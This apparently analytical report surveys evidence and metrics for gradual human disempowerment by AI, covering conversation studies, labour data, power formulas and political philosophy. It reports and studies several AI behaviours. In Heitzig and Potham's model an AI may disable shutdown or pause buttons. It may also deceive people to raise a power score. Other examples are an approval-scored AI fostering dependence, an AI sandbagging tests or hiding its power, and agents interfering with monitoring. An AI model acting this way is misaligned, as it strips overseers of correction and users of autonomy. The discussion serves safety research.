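The risk was highest on subjects where people's own values matter most. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and about 5% for society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of use. In some conversations, users asked what to write to a romantic interest, accepted the AI's message almost word for word and came back for the next one, 50 to 100 times or more. The AI also chose the emojis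 and told users how many hours to wait before replying.

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. People talked about risky subjects more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models. The researchers could not establish the cause. They suggest that users may have become more willing to talk about personal problems, or that different users may have started to leave ratings.

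Better models could produce such a rise even if people used AI exactly as before. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations. They rate 500 of them to complain about basic mistakes, and 20 of the other 500 have disempowerment potential. If a better model reduces the complaints to 100, users will rate only 600 conversations, and the share with disempowerment potential will rise from 2% to 3.3%, even though the number is still 20.

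### Does AI change people's judgment?

Delegation harms people's judgment if they end up believing or doing things that they would reject on reflection. Sharma and colleagues found direct signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% that they had acted against their own values. Some users sent messages the AI had drafted and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Others adopted conspiracy theories, and some of them ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of these users expressed no regret. The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret taking an AI's advice may never go back and tell it.

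Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher proportion of thumbs up than average, and so did those in which users had actually adopted distorted beliefs. Approval fell well below average only when users showed signs, often including regret, of having judged or acted against their own values. This pattern makes sense because people don't recognize their own false beliefs as false. It also means that user satisfaction is a poor safeguard against this kind of harm.

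Ratings matter because developers use people's preferences to train AI. A common method trains a preference model to predict which answers people will like, then uses it to reward another model for producing them. Sharma and colleagues tested one preference model on 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers. When it picked the best of up to 32 answers, disempowering ones stayed about as common, so it gave little protection against them. However, it did not favour them as strongly as users' ratings would suggest.

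The study doesn't compare AI advice with human advice. Long before chatbots existed, people sought reassurance from friends, priests and astrologers, and regretted sending messages that someone else had drafted. AI might make this more common, or it might only leave a written record of it. Users may also have approved of some conversations because the AI gave them a clear answer in a crisis, which can be what a person needs. The researchers saw only single conversations with one company's AI, so they could not follow anyone over time or tell whether other chatbots are better or worse.

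Controlled experiments come closer to showing that AI changes judgment. Maurice Jakesch and coauthors, cited by Sharma and colleagues, found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions in the finished texts. Myra Cheng and coauthors found that flattering AI made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. Lennart Luettgau and coauthors found that people readily follow AI's personal advice, but that doing so doesn't improve their well-being. AI can therefore influence what people say and do, but it is harder to know whether their judgment is worse after several years of using it.

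### Are people losing influence over institutions?

A person can keep good judgment and still lose leverage because her employer no longer needs her. Sharma and colleagues suggest one way individual and institutional losses could be connected. Before people compete with fully autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If these teams are more efficient but their members routinely accept AI's values in place of their own, more and more important work will reflect values that nobody chose. The conversations they studied cannot test this hypothesis.

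#### Workers' share of income

Workers' share of income is the regular statistic most closely tied to their leverage. In the United States, it fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). In the third quarter it fell to 52.7% of business output outside farming, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, fell to 49.6% that quarter (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). By that measure, 2026 could become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

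These records fit the theory that automation moves income from workers to owners, but inflation may explain part of the latest fall. Judging by Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, consumer prices rose by about 3.5% over the year to the third quarter, while labour costs per unit of output rose by only 1.8%. Firms that raise prices faster than their labour costs rise keep more of their revenue, whether or not they use AI.

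Workers' share of national income had been falling since around 2000, long before ChatGPT, and economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growing dominance of large companies. AI might lower the share without replacing any workers, if chipmakers and their shareholders earn enormous profits from the boom.

If machines were rapidly replacing workers, output per hour should also be growing unusually fast. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, barely more than the average of 2.2% since 1947. Growth jumped to an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, but a single quarter is weak evidence because quarterly figures vary a lot.

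#### Jobs that AI can do

Call centres are a good place to look for early job losses, since chatbots can do much of the work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-on-year fall. In middle-income countries, call centres grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT came out, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. Of the call centre workers who moved to new jobs, only 10.8% reached better-paid technical or customer-success roles. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

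The Philippines seems to be an exception. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan notes that contact centres and related businesses there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, also describes rapid growth in overseas call centres and quotes the economist Torsten Slok's view that AI is "fueling its expansion".

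Both sets of figures could be right. The decline that Revelio Labs found began in rich countries, so some of the jobs may have moved to the Philippines because wages are lower there. AI could also help Philippine firms win contracts. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which AI raised the productivity of customer support workers by 15%, with the largest gains for the least experienced. But the industry might have grown faster without AI. The industry has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, though the old target required growth of 9.6% a year and may have been too ambitious. American proposals to restrict offshoring could also be discouraging investment.

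Evidence about the wider job market is also mixed. Punongbayan reports that in June 2026 Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment. In August, Stanford researchers found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI had lagged behind that of their peers in other jobs, mostly because employers hired fewer of them. The researchers did not claim that AI was the cause. Exposed industries such as software might, for example, be correcting for overhiring a few years earlier.

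Even if AI caused all of the decline in call-centre employment, that would not show that workers in general had lost influence. A 5% fall in one occupation is small, and people who leave it still vote and pay taxes. But the weaker hiring of young people deserves attention because, if employers automate the simple tasks through which beginners learn, there may be fewer experts in 20 years who can tell when AI is wrong.

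#### AI in government

There is much less evidence about government decisions. Sharma and colleagues mention that British members of parliament appear to use AI to write speeches, citing a 2025 *Pimlico Journal* article that found sudden increases in phrases typical of AI in the official record of debates. These increases are suggestive, but people also pick up fashionable phrases from one another. Even if AI did write the speeches, politicians have long used speechwriters, and the wording of a speech does not show who decided how its speaker would vote. To show a loss of influence, researchers would need evidence that AI had changed government decisions in ways that voters did not want and could not correct.

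### What would distinguish helpful delegation from a lasting loss?

Helpful delegation and a lasting loss of influence may look the same at first, because in both cases people hand over work and are pleased with the results. For example, doctors at two hospitals might agree with an AI system's reading of scans 99% of the time, in one case because they look carefully and the system is nearly always right, and in the other because they have stopped looking. Both hospitals would overrule the AI at the same rate, so that rate can't show which doctors are still checking the scans.

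Planted errors could test whether people still catch an AI system's mistakes. Airports already insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to check whether security staff notice them. A hospital could give its doctors some AI readings it knew were wrong, and correct them before they affected any patient. Doctors who caught 90% of the errors would still be supervising the system, but those who caught only 20% would have a veto and rarely know when to use it.

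An organisation could also practise working without AI. A tax office might switch off its AI systems for one day a year, record how much work its staff could do, and estimate how long they would need to restore full service without AI. If that estimate grew from a week to three years, the office would be losing its ability to go back, even if taxpayers were happier with the service. This test would be one of the few direct measures of how reversible a handover to AI is. A longer estimate would not by itself prove that people had lost influence. No modern bank could quickly return to paper either, yet its customers still have influence because they can move their money.

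For individuals, the best test might be to ask them months later whether they stand by the decisions they made with AI. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews with users, studies that cover several conversations, and randomised trials. Researchers could give one group an assistant that helps them clarify their values and another group an assistant that only tells them what to do, then compare the groups' decisions and regrets after a year. Even this test would miss people whose values the AI had changed, because they might be satisfied with decisions they would once have rejected.

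The most direct evidence of human influence over institutions would come from measuring how much they still respond to people. Researchers could repeat Gilens and Page's comparison of policy with public opinion for agencies that adopted AI early and similar agencies that adopted it late. If complaints, court rulings and elections had less and less effect on the early adopters' decisions, while their effect on the late adopters' decisions stayed the same, AI would be a plausible cause.

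| Indicator | Helpful delegation | Lasting loss of influence | Who collects it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted AI errors that reviewers catch | Stays high | Falls | Nobody, across institutions |
| Time needed to restore a service without AI | Stays manageable | Keeps growing | Nobody, across institutions |
| Decisions that people still endorse a year later | Most of them | Fewer each year | Nobody, on a large scale |
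| Response to votes, complaints and court rulings | As strong as before | Weaker where AI makes or shapes decisions | Nobody, in a way that isolates the effect of AI |
| Workers' share of income | May fall, but people keep other kinds of leverage | Falls along with other kinds of leverage | Statistical agencies |
| Hiring of beginners in exposed jobs | Recovers as new routes into skilled work open | Stays low until few experts remain | Researchers with payroll data |

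The two indicators already collected are both about work, and both can change for many reasons besides AI. Collecting the others would require cooperation from organisations that may not want to publish the results. A hospital has little to gain from announcing that its doctors missed most of the planted errors, so regulators might have to require such tests. The tests would also need to start while people still do much of the work themselves, because nobody in 2036 will be able to find out how well a ministry could have managed without AI in 2026.

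## How can the power of people and of AI be measured?

An organisation might use planted errors and practice days without AI to check whether its staff are still in control, but these tests couldn't show whether people and AI agents have equal power. Comparing their power requires a common measure. Researchers have proposed several, which differ mainly in whether they count what a person or AI agent can change or what they can get.

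### Influence over what happens next

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed measuring an agent's power by how much its actions can affect what it later perceives, a quantity they called "empowerment". A woman in a room with four doors, each leading to a different room, has an empowerment of 2 bits, because picking one of four results takes two yes-or-no choices. If all four doors led to the same corridor, her empowerment would be zero.

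The formula comes from the theory of communication. It treats actions as a message and later perceptions as the signal that arrives:

E = max I(A; S)

A is a sequence of actions, and S is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. The mutual information, I(A; S), is the average number of bits that S reveals about A. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent could choose its actions, and engineers call it the channel capacity. Randomness in the effects of actions lowers this capacity. If the doors sometimes led to the wrong room, the room where the woman ended up would reveal less about which door she had picked.

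Empowerment measures what an agent could do rather than what it does, so the woman has 2 bits even if she always takes the door on the left. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013) likewise notes that the probabilities that achieve the maximum in the formula are not those with which an empowerment-driven agent chooses its actions.

Measuring empowerment requires no list of goals, so the measure could in principle apply to a bacterium, a person or an AI system. But it counts only influence that the agent can perceive, so it leaves out a shopper's effect on factory workers she never hears about. It also ignores whether the influence is useful. Klyubin and colleagues note that being able to produce a flash of light in the dark increases an agent's empowerment, even if the flash doesn't help the agent.

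The second omission could be serious if an AI tried to maximise people's empowerment. Suppose a hospital patient can have either a lamp with 1,024 shades or four buttons that call a nurse, raise the bed, order food and close the blinds. The lamp provides 10 bits of empowerment and the buttons 2, so the AI would install the lamp. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an AI maximising empowerment can make such a choice even when the other option would let a person attain every goal she might have.

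They also study "goal revelation", which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. Suppose an electrician rewires a lift so that every button leads to a wrong floor. An observer who knows the wiring can still work out where each passenger wanted to go, so goal revelation is unchanged, but passengers who trust the labels never get there.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that if people can reliably attain their goals, goal revelation and empowerment must also be high, but that neither guarantees attainment. In simulated random environments, the three measures were correlated but ranked the same situation highest only about half the time.

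### The ability to attain goals

Heitzig and Potham measure power by the goals people could achieve. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the revised version of their human-power objective, the AI considers a wide range of goals a person might have, without trying to guess which she actually has. For each goal, it predicts how she would act if she pursued it, including the mistakes she would probably make and the social norms she would follow.

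The calculation begins with C, a person's capability to attain one goal. C is 1 if she has already attained the goal, and 0 if she hasn't and no steps remain. Otherwise, C is its average value one step later, multiplied by a number γ slightly below 1. In effect, C is the probability that she attains the goal, reduced slightly for delay. If she is certain to succeed in ten steps and γ is 0.99, C is about 0.90.

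Her individual power, I, combines these capabilities across all the goals:

I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

If someone can secure any one of four outcomes, her squared probabilities add up to 4, which gives her 2 bits of power. Squaring gives extra weight to reliable options. Suppose instead that she can only choose between two coin tosses, one for tea or coffee and the other for juice or milk. She can get each drink with a probability of one half, so the squares add up to 1 and she has 0 bits. A guaranteed choice between tea and coffee would give her 1 bit.

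Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms, conditions they think any sensible measure should meet. The measure should depend only on the chances of attaining goals, not on the goals' names, and a better chance of attaining any goal should mean more power. Goals that are equally attainable in two situations shouldn't affect which situation ranks higher. These conditions imply that the measure adds up some function of each chance.

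If the function should also favor reliable options, and delaying everything equally should not change any ranking, then it must be a power of C with an exponent above 1. Power over unrelated parts of life should add up, so the measure must use a logarithm. For example, someone who can choose among four jobs and, independently, between two cities has eight combinations, which is 2 + 1 = 3 bits.

Several formulas for C would satisfy the axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest. They also chose 2 as the exponent, which the axioms leave open, partly for its symmetry. With this exponent, a person who fully controls which of four outcomes occurs has +2 bits. If each outcome has a probability of 25% whatever she does, she has −2 bits, and if one outcome is certain whatever she does, she has zero.

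### From one person to everyone

The next formula combines individuals' power into aggregate human power, P:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

The number ξ sets how much extra weight P gives to the weakest people. In an example with ξ = 1, one person can secure any of four outcomes (2 bits) and another either of two (1 bit). The sum is 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75, so P is 0.415. The table compares this example with two other situations. For illustration, it also gives an AI's power, measured in the same way, although the formula does not include it.

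| Situation | First person | Second person | AI | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 2 bits | 1 bit | 5 bits | 0.415 |
| People equalised | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 5 bits | 0.5 |
| Both people gain half a bit, AI gains 15 | 2.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 20 bits | 0.915 |

Equalising the two people raises P even though their combined number of bits stays at 3. P is highest in the last row, even though the gap between people and AI is much wider there, because P measures human power rather than parity with AI. At the start, the AI could secure 32 outcomes, eight times as many as the first person. At the end, it can secure about a million, roughly 185,000 times as many.

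The form of P again follows from axioms. P must treat people alike, rise when anyone gains power, and rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one, as long as their ranks do not reverse. Another axiom, "disempowerment focus", requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave P unchanged. P therefore falls a lot when a poor person loses power but hardly rises when a billionaire gains it.

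That protection weakens as the number of people grows. If ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one can make up for the other losing her last choice between two options. But if three people have 1 bit each, P rises when one loses that choice and the other two each end up with more than 2 bits. The value of ξ would have to be about 33 to protect one person's last choice against gains to eight billion others.

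A measure built from individuals can also miss what people can only do together. Suppose two parties are equally likely to win an election with millions of voters. One vote almost never decides the result, so whatever a voter does, each party has about a 50% chance. The squares of these two probabilities add up to 0.5, which contributes −1 bit to her measured power. If the government rigs the election, the result is certain and the contribution is 0 bits. Rigging a fair election would therefore raise every voter's measured power by 1 bit, unless the AI foresaw that the winners would later take away other options.

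Heitzig and Potham mention that the metric could include the power of groups. In a fair election, voters together can secure either result, which gives them 1 bit of power, while in a rigged one they have none. Since gradual disempowerment is largely a loss of collective influence, including group power seems essential for measuring it.

### From measuring power to choosing actions

An AI that looked only at P today might let people use up resources they will need tomorrow. Heitzig and Potham therefore define long-term power, L. In its simplest version, it is

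L = −log₂ E[2^(−ηP₀) + g·2^(−ηP₁) + g²·2^(−ηP₂) + …]

P₀, P₁ and P₂ are aggregate power now, one step later and two steps later, and E is the average over the futures the AI considers possible. The number g, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight, and η sets how strongly L penalises swings over time. Suppose η is 1 and g is close enough to 1 to ignore. Two steps with P = 1 give a sum of 1, while one step with P = 0 and one with P = 2 give 1.25. A lower sum means more long-term power, so the AI prefers steady power. The axioms also allow formulas that ignore or favour swings, but Heitzig and Potham rejected those because they wanted the AI to avoid periods of low aggregate power.

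The AI then chooses its actions at random, but favours those that lead to more long-term power. The probability of an action is proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power the AI expects after it. If β is 5, an action with one more bit of expected power is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham don't want the AI to always pick the highest-scoring action, because the metric will almost certainly leave out some aspect of power, and an AI that maximised the score might sacrifice that aspect.

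### How would such an AI behave?

An AI with this objective would limit the number of options it offered people. In Heitzig and Potham's model, people choose correctly less often as a menu grows. For someone of moderate reliability (a score of 3 on the model's scale), the formula gives these results:

| Options on the menu | Chance of choosing correctly | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.8 bits |
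| 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 bits |

The best menu for this person has about 19 options. An AI that maximised empowerment would offer her as many as it could, because empowerment takes no account of her mistakes.

For the same reason, the AI would sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and γ is 0.99. If the AI obeys at once, her capability to get what she wants is 0.891. Asking her to confirm once raises this to 0.964, but asking twice lowers it to 0.958 because of the extra delay and chances to make a mistake, so the AI would ask once and then obey. It would also make binding promises about how it would respond to particular orders, since people can plan better around an AI they can predict.

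The AI would usually let people pause it, because it could go back to helping afterwards, but it would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because its help would then be lost for good. It could disable the pause button too. In one simulation, a person had 100 units of power with the AI's help and 90 without. The AI left the pause button enabled only if the chance that she would press it at any step was below about 1 in 11. This limit would fall to about 1 in 100 if the AI's help were worth ten times as much, according to an approximate formula in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

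The AI would have more reason to prevent a pause as people came to depend on it more, which is worrying in a remedy for gradual disempowerment. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it may break down or turn harmful at any time, which would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it too much. They have not shown that this would be enough to keep the pause button enabled.

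#### Manipulation and accidental power

Heitzig and Potham also warn that the AI might deceive people for the sake of their power. In their example, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a 75% chance of success. If only one does, she has a 33% chance and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a 17% chance.

When two people have accurate beliefs about each other, one cooperates and the other takes advantage. But the AI could convince each that the other will refuse to cooperate. Each would then cooperate to avoid the worst result, and the metric P would be about 1.5 bits higher than if the AI had been honest. Because deception can raise P in this way, Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for leaving people with false beliefs about one another.

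Their other warning is that an AI might gain more power than people do, without seeking it, while it works to empower them. For example, it might open a series of boxes, each with ten switches that control different parts of the world. People can read the labels on four of the switches, but only the AI can read the other six. The AI hands over the four and moves on to the next box, because handing over switches that people can't use would waste time. After five boxes, the person has 20 switches and the AI has 30. In one variant, the next box appears only after the AI has flipped its own switches, so it also uses its extra power.

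Something similar could happen in research if an AI shared all its findings but only other AI systems could understand most of them. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem, since people's power rises too. Someone who fears domination would say it is, because the person now depends on how the AI uses its 30 switches.

#### The gridworld experiment

The evidence that an AI could learn to follow this objective comes from a very small experiment. Heitzig and Potham built a gridworld, a simulated floor plan divided into cells, in which a locked door separated a simulated person from her goal cell. Only a robot could fetch the key and open the door. The robot wasn't told which cell was her goal, and its list of possible goals included every open cell.

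The researchers first trained a model of how the person would move towards each possible goal. They then trained the robot, rewarding it only for increasing her power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside so that she could get through. It learned to step aside even though nobody had told it that standing in a doorway takes away someone's options.

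The experiment had only one person and one robot, so it couldn't test how the AI would share power among people or whether it would deceive them. It also didn't compare the robot's power with the person's. Helping one person can harm others. Oberman, whose own index appears below, cites 2025 work by Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner in which assistants that empowered one person disempowered bystanders. The metric also becomes much harder to calculate with more people, goals and possible events. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people and for independent researchers to try to break the approach.

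### Losing power to an adviser

AI can also reduce people's power just by giving advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, proposes an index for this case. It starts from reliance, ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. Reliance changes from one exchange to the next:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + h(1 − ε)

Here δ is how quickly the habit fades, and h is how strongly the latest message encourages reliance. For example, a driver who checks every route at first may no longer check a year later, or be able to find her way alone, even though nobody forced her to follow the directions.

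Oberman measures her power by what she could guarantee herself if the AI gave the worst possible advice. Suppose that each day she chooses between a hard task she values, worth 1, and an easy one, worth 0. Without the AI, she would always choose the hard task. If she follows the AI's advice 30% of the time, she can guarantee herself an average of 0.7 a day, because the AI could recommend the easy task every time.

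The index compares what she could have attained alone at the start with what she can expect to attain now:

disempowerment = displacement + lost guarantee − credit for good advice

Displacement is the damage already done to her circumstances. If an adviser talked her into selling her house, ignoring the adviser afterwards would not get it back. The lost guarantee is the 0.3 in the example. If the AI recommends the hard task every day, the credit is also 0.3 and the index is zero. But her guarantee is still only 0.7, so she could be worse off if the AI changed. Together, the two figures distinguish doing badly from being in someone else's power, which a single score of well-being would not do.

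An AI might encourage people to rely on it without seeking power. Oberman considers an AI scored on users' approval, and assumes that people who rely on it more also rate it more highly. In one example, a message that builds dependence immediately lowers approval by 0.1 points and closes 1% of the gap between the user's current reliance and total reliance. In a conversation of 15 rounds, the first such message would later add about 0.097 points, after discounting, so the AI scores higher by giving its most helpful answer every time. In 16 rounds, the message would add 0.102 points, so the AI scores higher by building dependence.

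Therefore, even if people ignore most of the AI's advice in a safety test at launch, the result may be a poor guide to their position a year later. Oberman proves that a fixed limit on reliance would limit how much of the guarantee is lost, and that wiping the AI's memory often enough would remove its incentive to make people dependent on it. Both measures would make the AI less useful without undoing displacement.

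In the index's model, a person either follows the AI's recommendation or does what she would have done anyway, so she never uses the advice to think of a better plan of her own. The index also leaves out skills that fade with disuse and goals that change, although both matter a great deal in gradual disempowerment. It covers only one person and one adviser. Oberman points out that a limit on reliance may not hold across a whole society, because the officials who enforce it would use AI too.

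### What would a parity term add?

Heitzig and Potham say that P could help people reason about the balance of power between humanity and AI. They also describe a version in which the AI works for a particular user but may not take actions that would lower aggregate human power in the long run. This rule would guarantee a minimum level of human power rather than set a ratio between human and AI power.

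A parity term would penalise the gap. With the simplest such term, the AI would maximise P − λG, where G is the AI's power minus people's average power, and λ is the weight of the penalty. In the example above, G grows from 3.5 bits to 18. With λ at 0.01, the score rises from 0.38 to 0.735, and the AI still prefers the future in which it gains 15 bits. With λ at 0.1, the score falls from 0.065 to −0.885, and the AI prefers to stay where it is. The preference flips when λ is about 0.034. None of the axioms determines the right weight, so someone would have to decide how much human power to give up for a smaller gap.

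The main reason for such a term is that the AI's forecasts may be wrong. An AI that predicts correctly already has a reason to limit its own power when that power endangers people. Heitzig and Potham discuss a version of the box example in which some of the switches would destroy the world. If these are common enough, the AI stops opening boxes because it might flip one by mistake. But they also warn that training could give an AI a convenient but inaccurate picture of the world, leading to "wishful thinking". A limit on the gap would still apply if the AI wrongly believed its own power to be harmless. It would also rule out some futures that are better for people, so measurement alone can't settle whether human power or parity is the better target.

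A parity term would also need a unit that means the same thing for people and AI, and Oberman gives reason to doubt that a good one exists. Oberman measures a person's power by what she can still secure, and an AI's by how far it could push the world from the course it would otherwise have taken, so the capacity to cause destruction counts as power for the AI. Oberman argues that a single measure for both would be misleading. Even two people can be hard to compare, such as one who is rich but housebound and another who is poor but mobile. Tarsney points to the same difficulty by proving that no complete ranking of positions by power can reliably predict an agent's choices.

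#### How could an AI or its owner game the measure?

The easiest way to manipulate the result would be to change the list of goals. An ordinary computer screen can display about 16.8 million colours. If each colour counted as a goal, a paint program would give its user 24 bits of power, more than the AI's 20 in the example, and a company could claim parity. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the metric, and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. This would stop anyone from picking a convenient list, but each colour would still count. Giving important goals more weight would help, but someone would have to decide for everyone else which goals are important.

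An AI could also understate its own power. It might deliberately do badly on tests, or leave property in the names of people who always follow its advice, so that they appear to hold the power. Oberman's index could expose this arrangement, because it would show how little those people could guarantee themselves if the advice turned bad.

P also depends on who is counted in the population. If the second person in the example no longer counted, P would jump from 0.415 to 2, although nobody had gained anything. The calculation would have to keep counting people who die or lose their legal status. Otherwise, the AI could raise its score by letting this happen to the weakest. Heitzig and Potham expect disputes about who counts as human and about how to compare populations of different sizes.

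Some of these tricks would be harder if outsiders did the measuring. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check that auditors could run on records of how people use an AI system. It compares how often people get what they pursue with how often they would have got it by chance. If 70% of bank customers who ask an AI for a refund receive one, but 68% would have received it anyway, asking gives them little power. Auditors would have to know what the customers wanted. The check also wouldn't measure the AI's own power, which auditors would need to know to judge parity.

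## Should AI be people's equal in power, or their servant or guardian?

Anyone choosing the weight of a parity term would first have to decide why equality between people and AI is worth having. The alternatives are for AI to be a servant, which does what people ask, or a guardian, which does what is good for them whether they ask or not. An equal has a position of its own, and people have to deal with it roughly as they deal with one another.

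### Justice and bargaining

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak in body and mind to resist them or make them regret mistreatment. He concluded that people should treat such creatures gently but would owe them no justice, and that the creatures could have no rights or property against their masters. Hume thought justice exists because it is useful to parties who each need the other to show restraint, and people would not need restraint from creatures that could not harm them.

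Hume put people in the stronger position. If AI systems became far more capable than people, the positions would be reversed, which suggests an argument for parity:

1. Parties reliably respect each other's rights only if each can make the other pay for violating them.
2. People could not make far more powerful AI systems pay.
3. People's rights would therefore be secure only if the two sides stayed roughly equal in power.

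*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* applies similar reasoning to negotiation. A standard model of bargaining by the mathematician John Nash shows how inequality affects the result. In its simplest form, each side gets what it could have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds. Suppose people and AI systems can produce 100 units together. If each side could produce 30 alone, the deal adds 40 and both end up with 50. If AI systems could produce 95 alone and people only 1, the deal adds 4 and people get 3. If AI systems could also seize the 1 unit people produce, people get 2.

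Hume's conclusion is hard to accept as a claim about what the strong owe the weak. Almost everyone thinks a newborn baby has rights, even though it can't make anyone regret mistreating it. An AI with good values might respect people's rights even if it had no reason to fear them. But the first premise above is about how parties behave, and Hume's own examples support it. He wrote that their superiority over Native Americans had tempted Europeans to throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity. People would take a large risk by relying on AI to resist the same temptation.

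A stronger reply is that justice doesn't require equality. A café owner can enforce a contract against a multinational because both are subject to the same courts. Even without a court, the weaker party only needs enough power to make abusing it not worthwhile. Most picnickers leave a wasp alone because it can sting, even though they are far stronger. The argument therefore supports giving people enough leverage to protect themselves, which is closer to a guaranteed minimum of power than to equal power. How much is enough depends on how far AI outperforms the courts and police people would otherwise turn to.

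### Living under another's will

If AI were certain to be kind, people would have less reason to worry about leverage. They would still have reason to worry about domination. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of anyone's capacity to interfere arbitrarily in one's life. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies this definition to AI. In premises, the argument is:

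1. People are unfree if someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that someone never does so.
2. AI with much more power than people could interfere at will, however good its intentions.
3. People who lived under such AI would therefore be unfree.

People already live under states. A state is much more powerful than any of its citizens and can imprison them. As Rost explains, Pettit thinks a state's coercion doesn't dominate citizens if they have "equally shared control" over those in power. That equality is among citizens, not between citizens and the state. A very powerful AI might likewise not dominate anyone if people jointly controlled it, so Pettit's view seems to recommend a servant rather than an equal.

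People could also dominate AI. If AI agents have interests of their own, an obedient agent lives under its owner's will much as people would live under an AI guardian's. Rough equality, under laws that bind both sides, might avoid both kinds of domination. This seems to be the best moral reason to want equality in particular, but it holds only if people can wrong AI agents.

The laws matter as much as the equality. Two neighbours with identical flamethrowers are equals, and each can still burn down the other's house.

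### Can people govern what they can't understand?

Rost mainly argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. The philosopher John Rawls, for example, held that governments must be able to justify their power with reasons that all citizens can follow. On Joseph Raz's less demanding view, an authority can be legitimate if people do better by following it, and they only need to be able to judge its track record. But they must be able to do so independently, which would be hard if a governing AI also compiled all the statistics.

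Rost tests an imagined superintelligent authority with limited powers against six requirements. It should be legitimate and accountable, people should be able to correct it and contest its decisions, and it should stay within its assigned scope and hold up under stress. It fails four of the six for structural reasons. Better institutions might solve the problems with scope and stress. The other two problems are how to justify power to citizens who can't understand the reasons for it, and how to prevent domination when the gap in capability is permanent. Rost thinks these need new political theory.

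When the gap is large, safeguards that used to be independent may also fail together. Suppose a parliament, a court and the press each miss 10% of a central bank's bad decisions, for unrelated reasons. Then only one in a thousand gets past all three. If an AI runs the bank and all three have to rely on its explanations, they may miss the same 10%, in which case one bad decision in ten gets through.

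Rost is concerned with AI that governs people, but the same problem arises when people govern AI. A legislature can delegate work to an agency because it can monitor the agency and take its powers back. If the agency understood the legislature far better than the legislature understood the agency, Rost warns, the relationship might invert. This suggests an argument for parity in capability:

1. People have real authority over AI only if they can tell what it is doing and judge whether it should.
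2. They can't do this if its abilities are far beyond theirs.
3. Real human authority therefore requires AI to stay roughly within human reach.

The second premise is open to doubt, since people supervise experts all the time. A patient who couldn't remove an appendix can still compare surgeons' survival rates, and people could use AI systems they trust to check the ones they don't. This works best when results are quick and easy to recognise. It works less well for decisions like a pension reform, which may take 50 years to judge. The comparison of surgeons also depends on someone other than the surgeon recording the deaths.

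Comparability is also different from equal capability. A smaller gap in capability probably makes an AI easier to understand, but doesn't guarantee it. An AI could match people's overall ability and still reason in ways that nobody could follow, and a more capable one might explain itself well.

The argument also doesn't show that AI is entitled to equal influence. If people shouldn't live under a government they can't understand, the simplest remedy is to keep AI they can't understand out of government. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that superior knowledge brings a right to rule. For example, a dietitian may know best what a family should eat, but that knowledge doesn't entitle her to choose their meals.

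### What would equality put at risk?

Parity would give a large share of influence to agents whose goals may be wrong. AI agents today have no votes and almost no property. If parity meant giving them half of all influence, any fault their goals shared would affect half of the world's decisions. OpenAI's agents have already interfered with monitoring during routine work, which is a reason not to give them political power.

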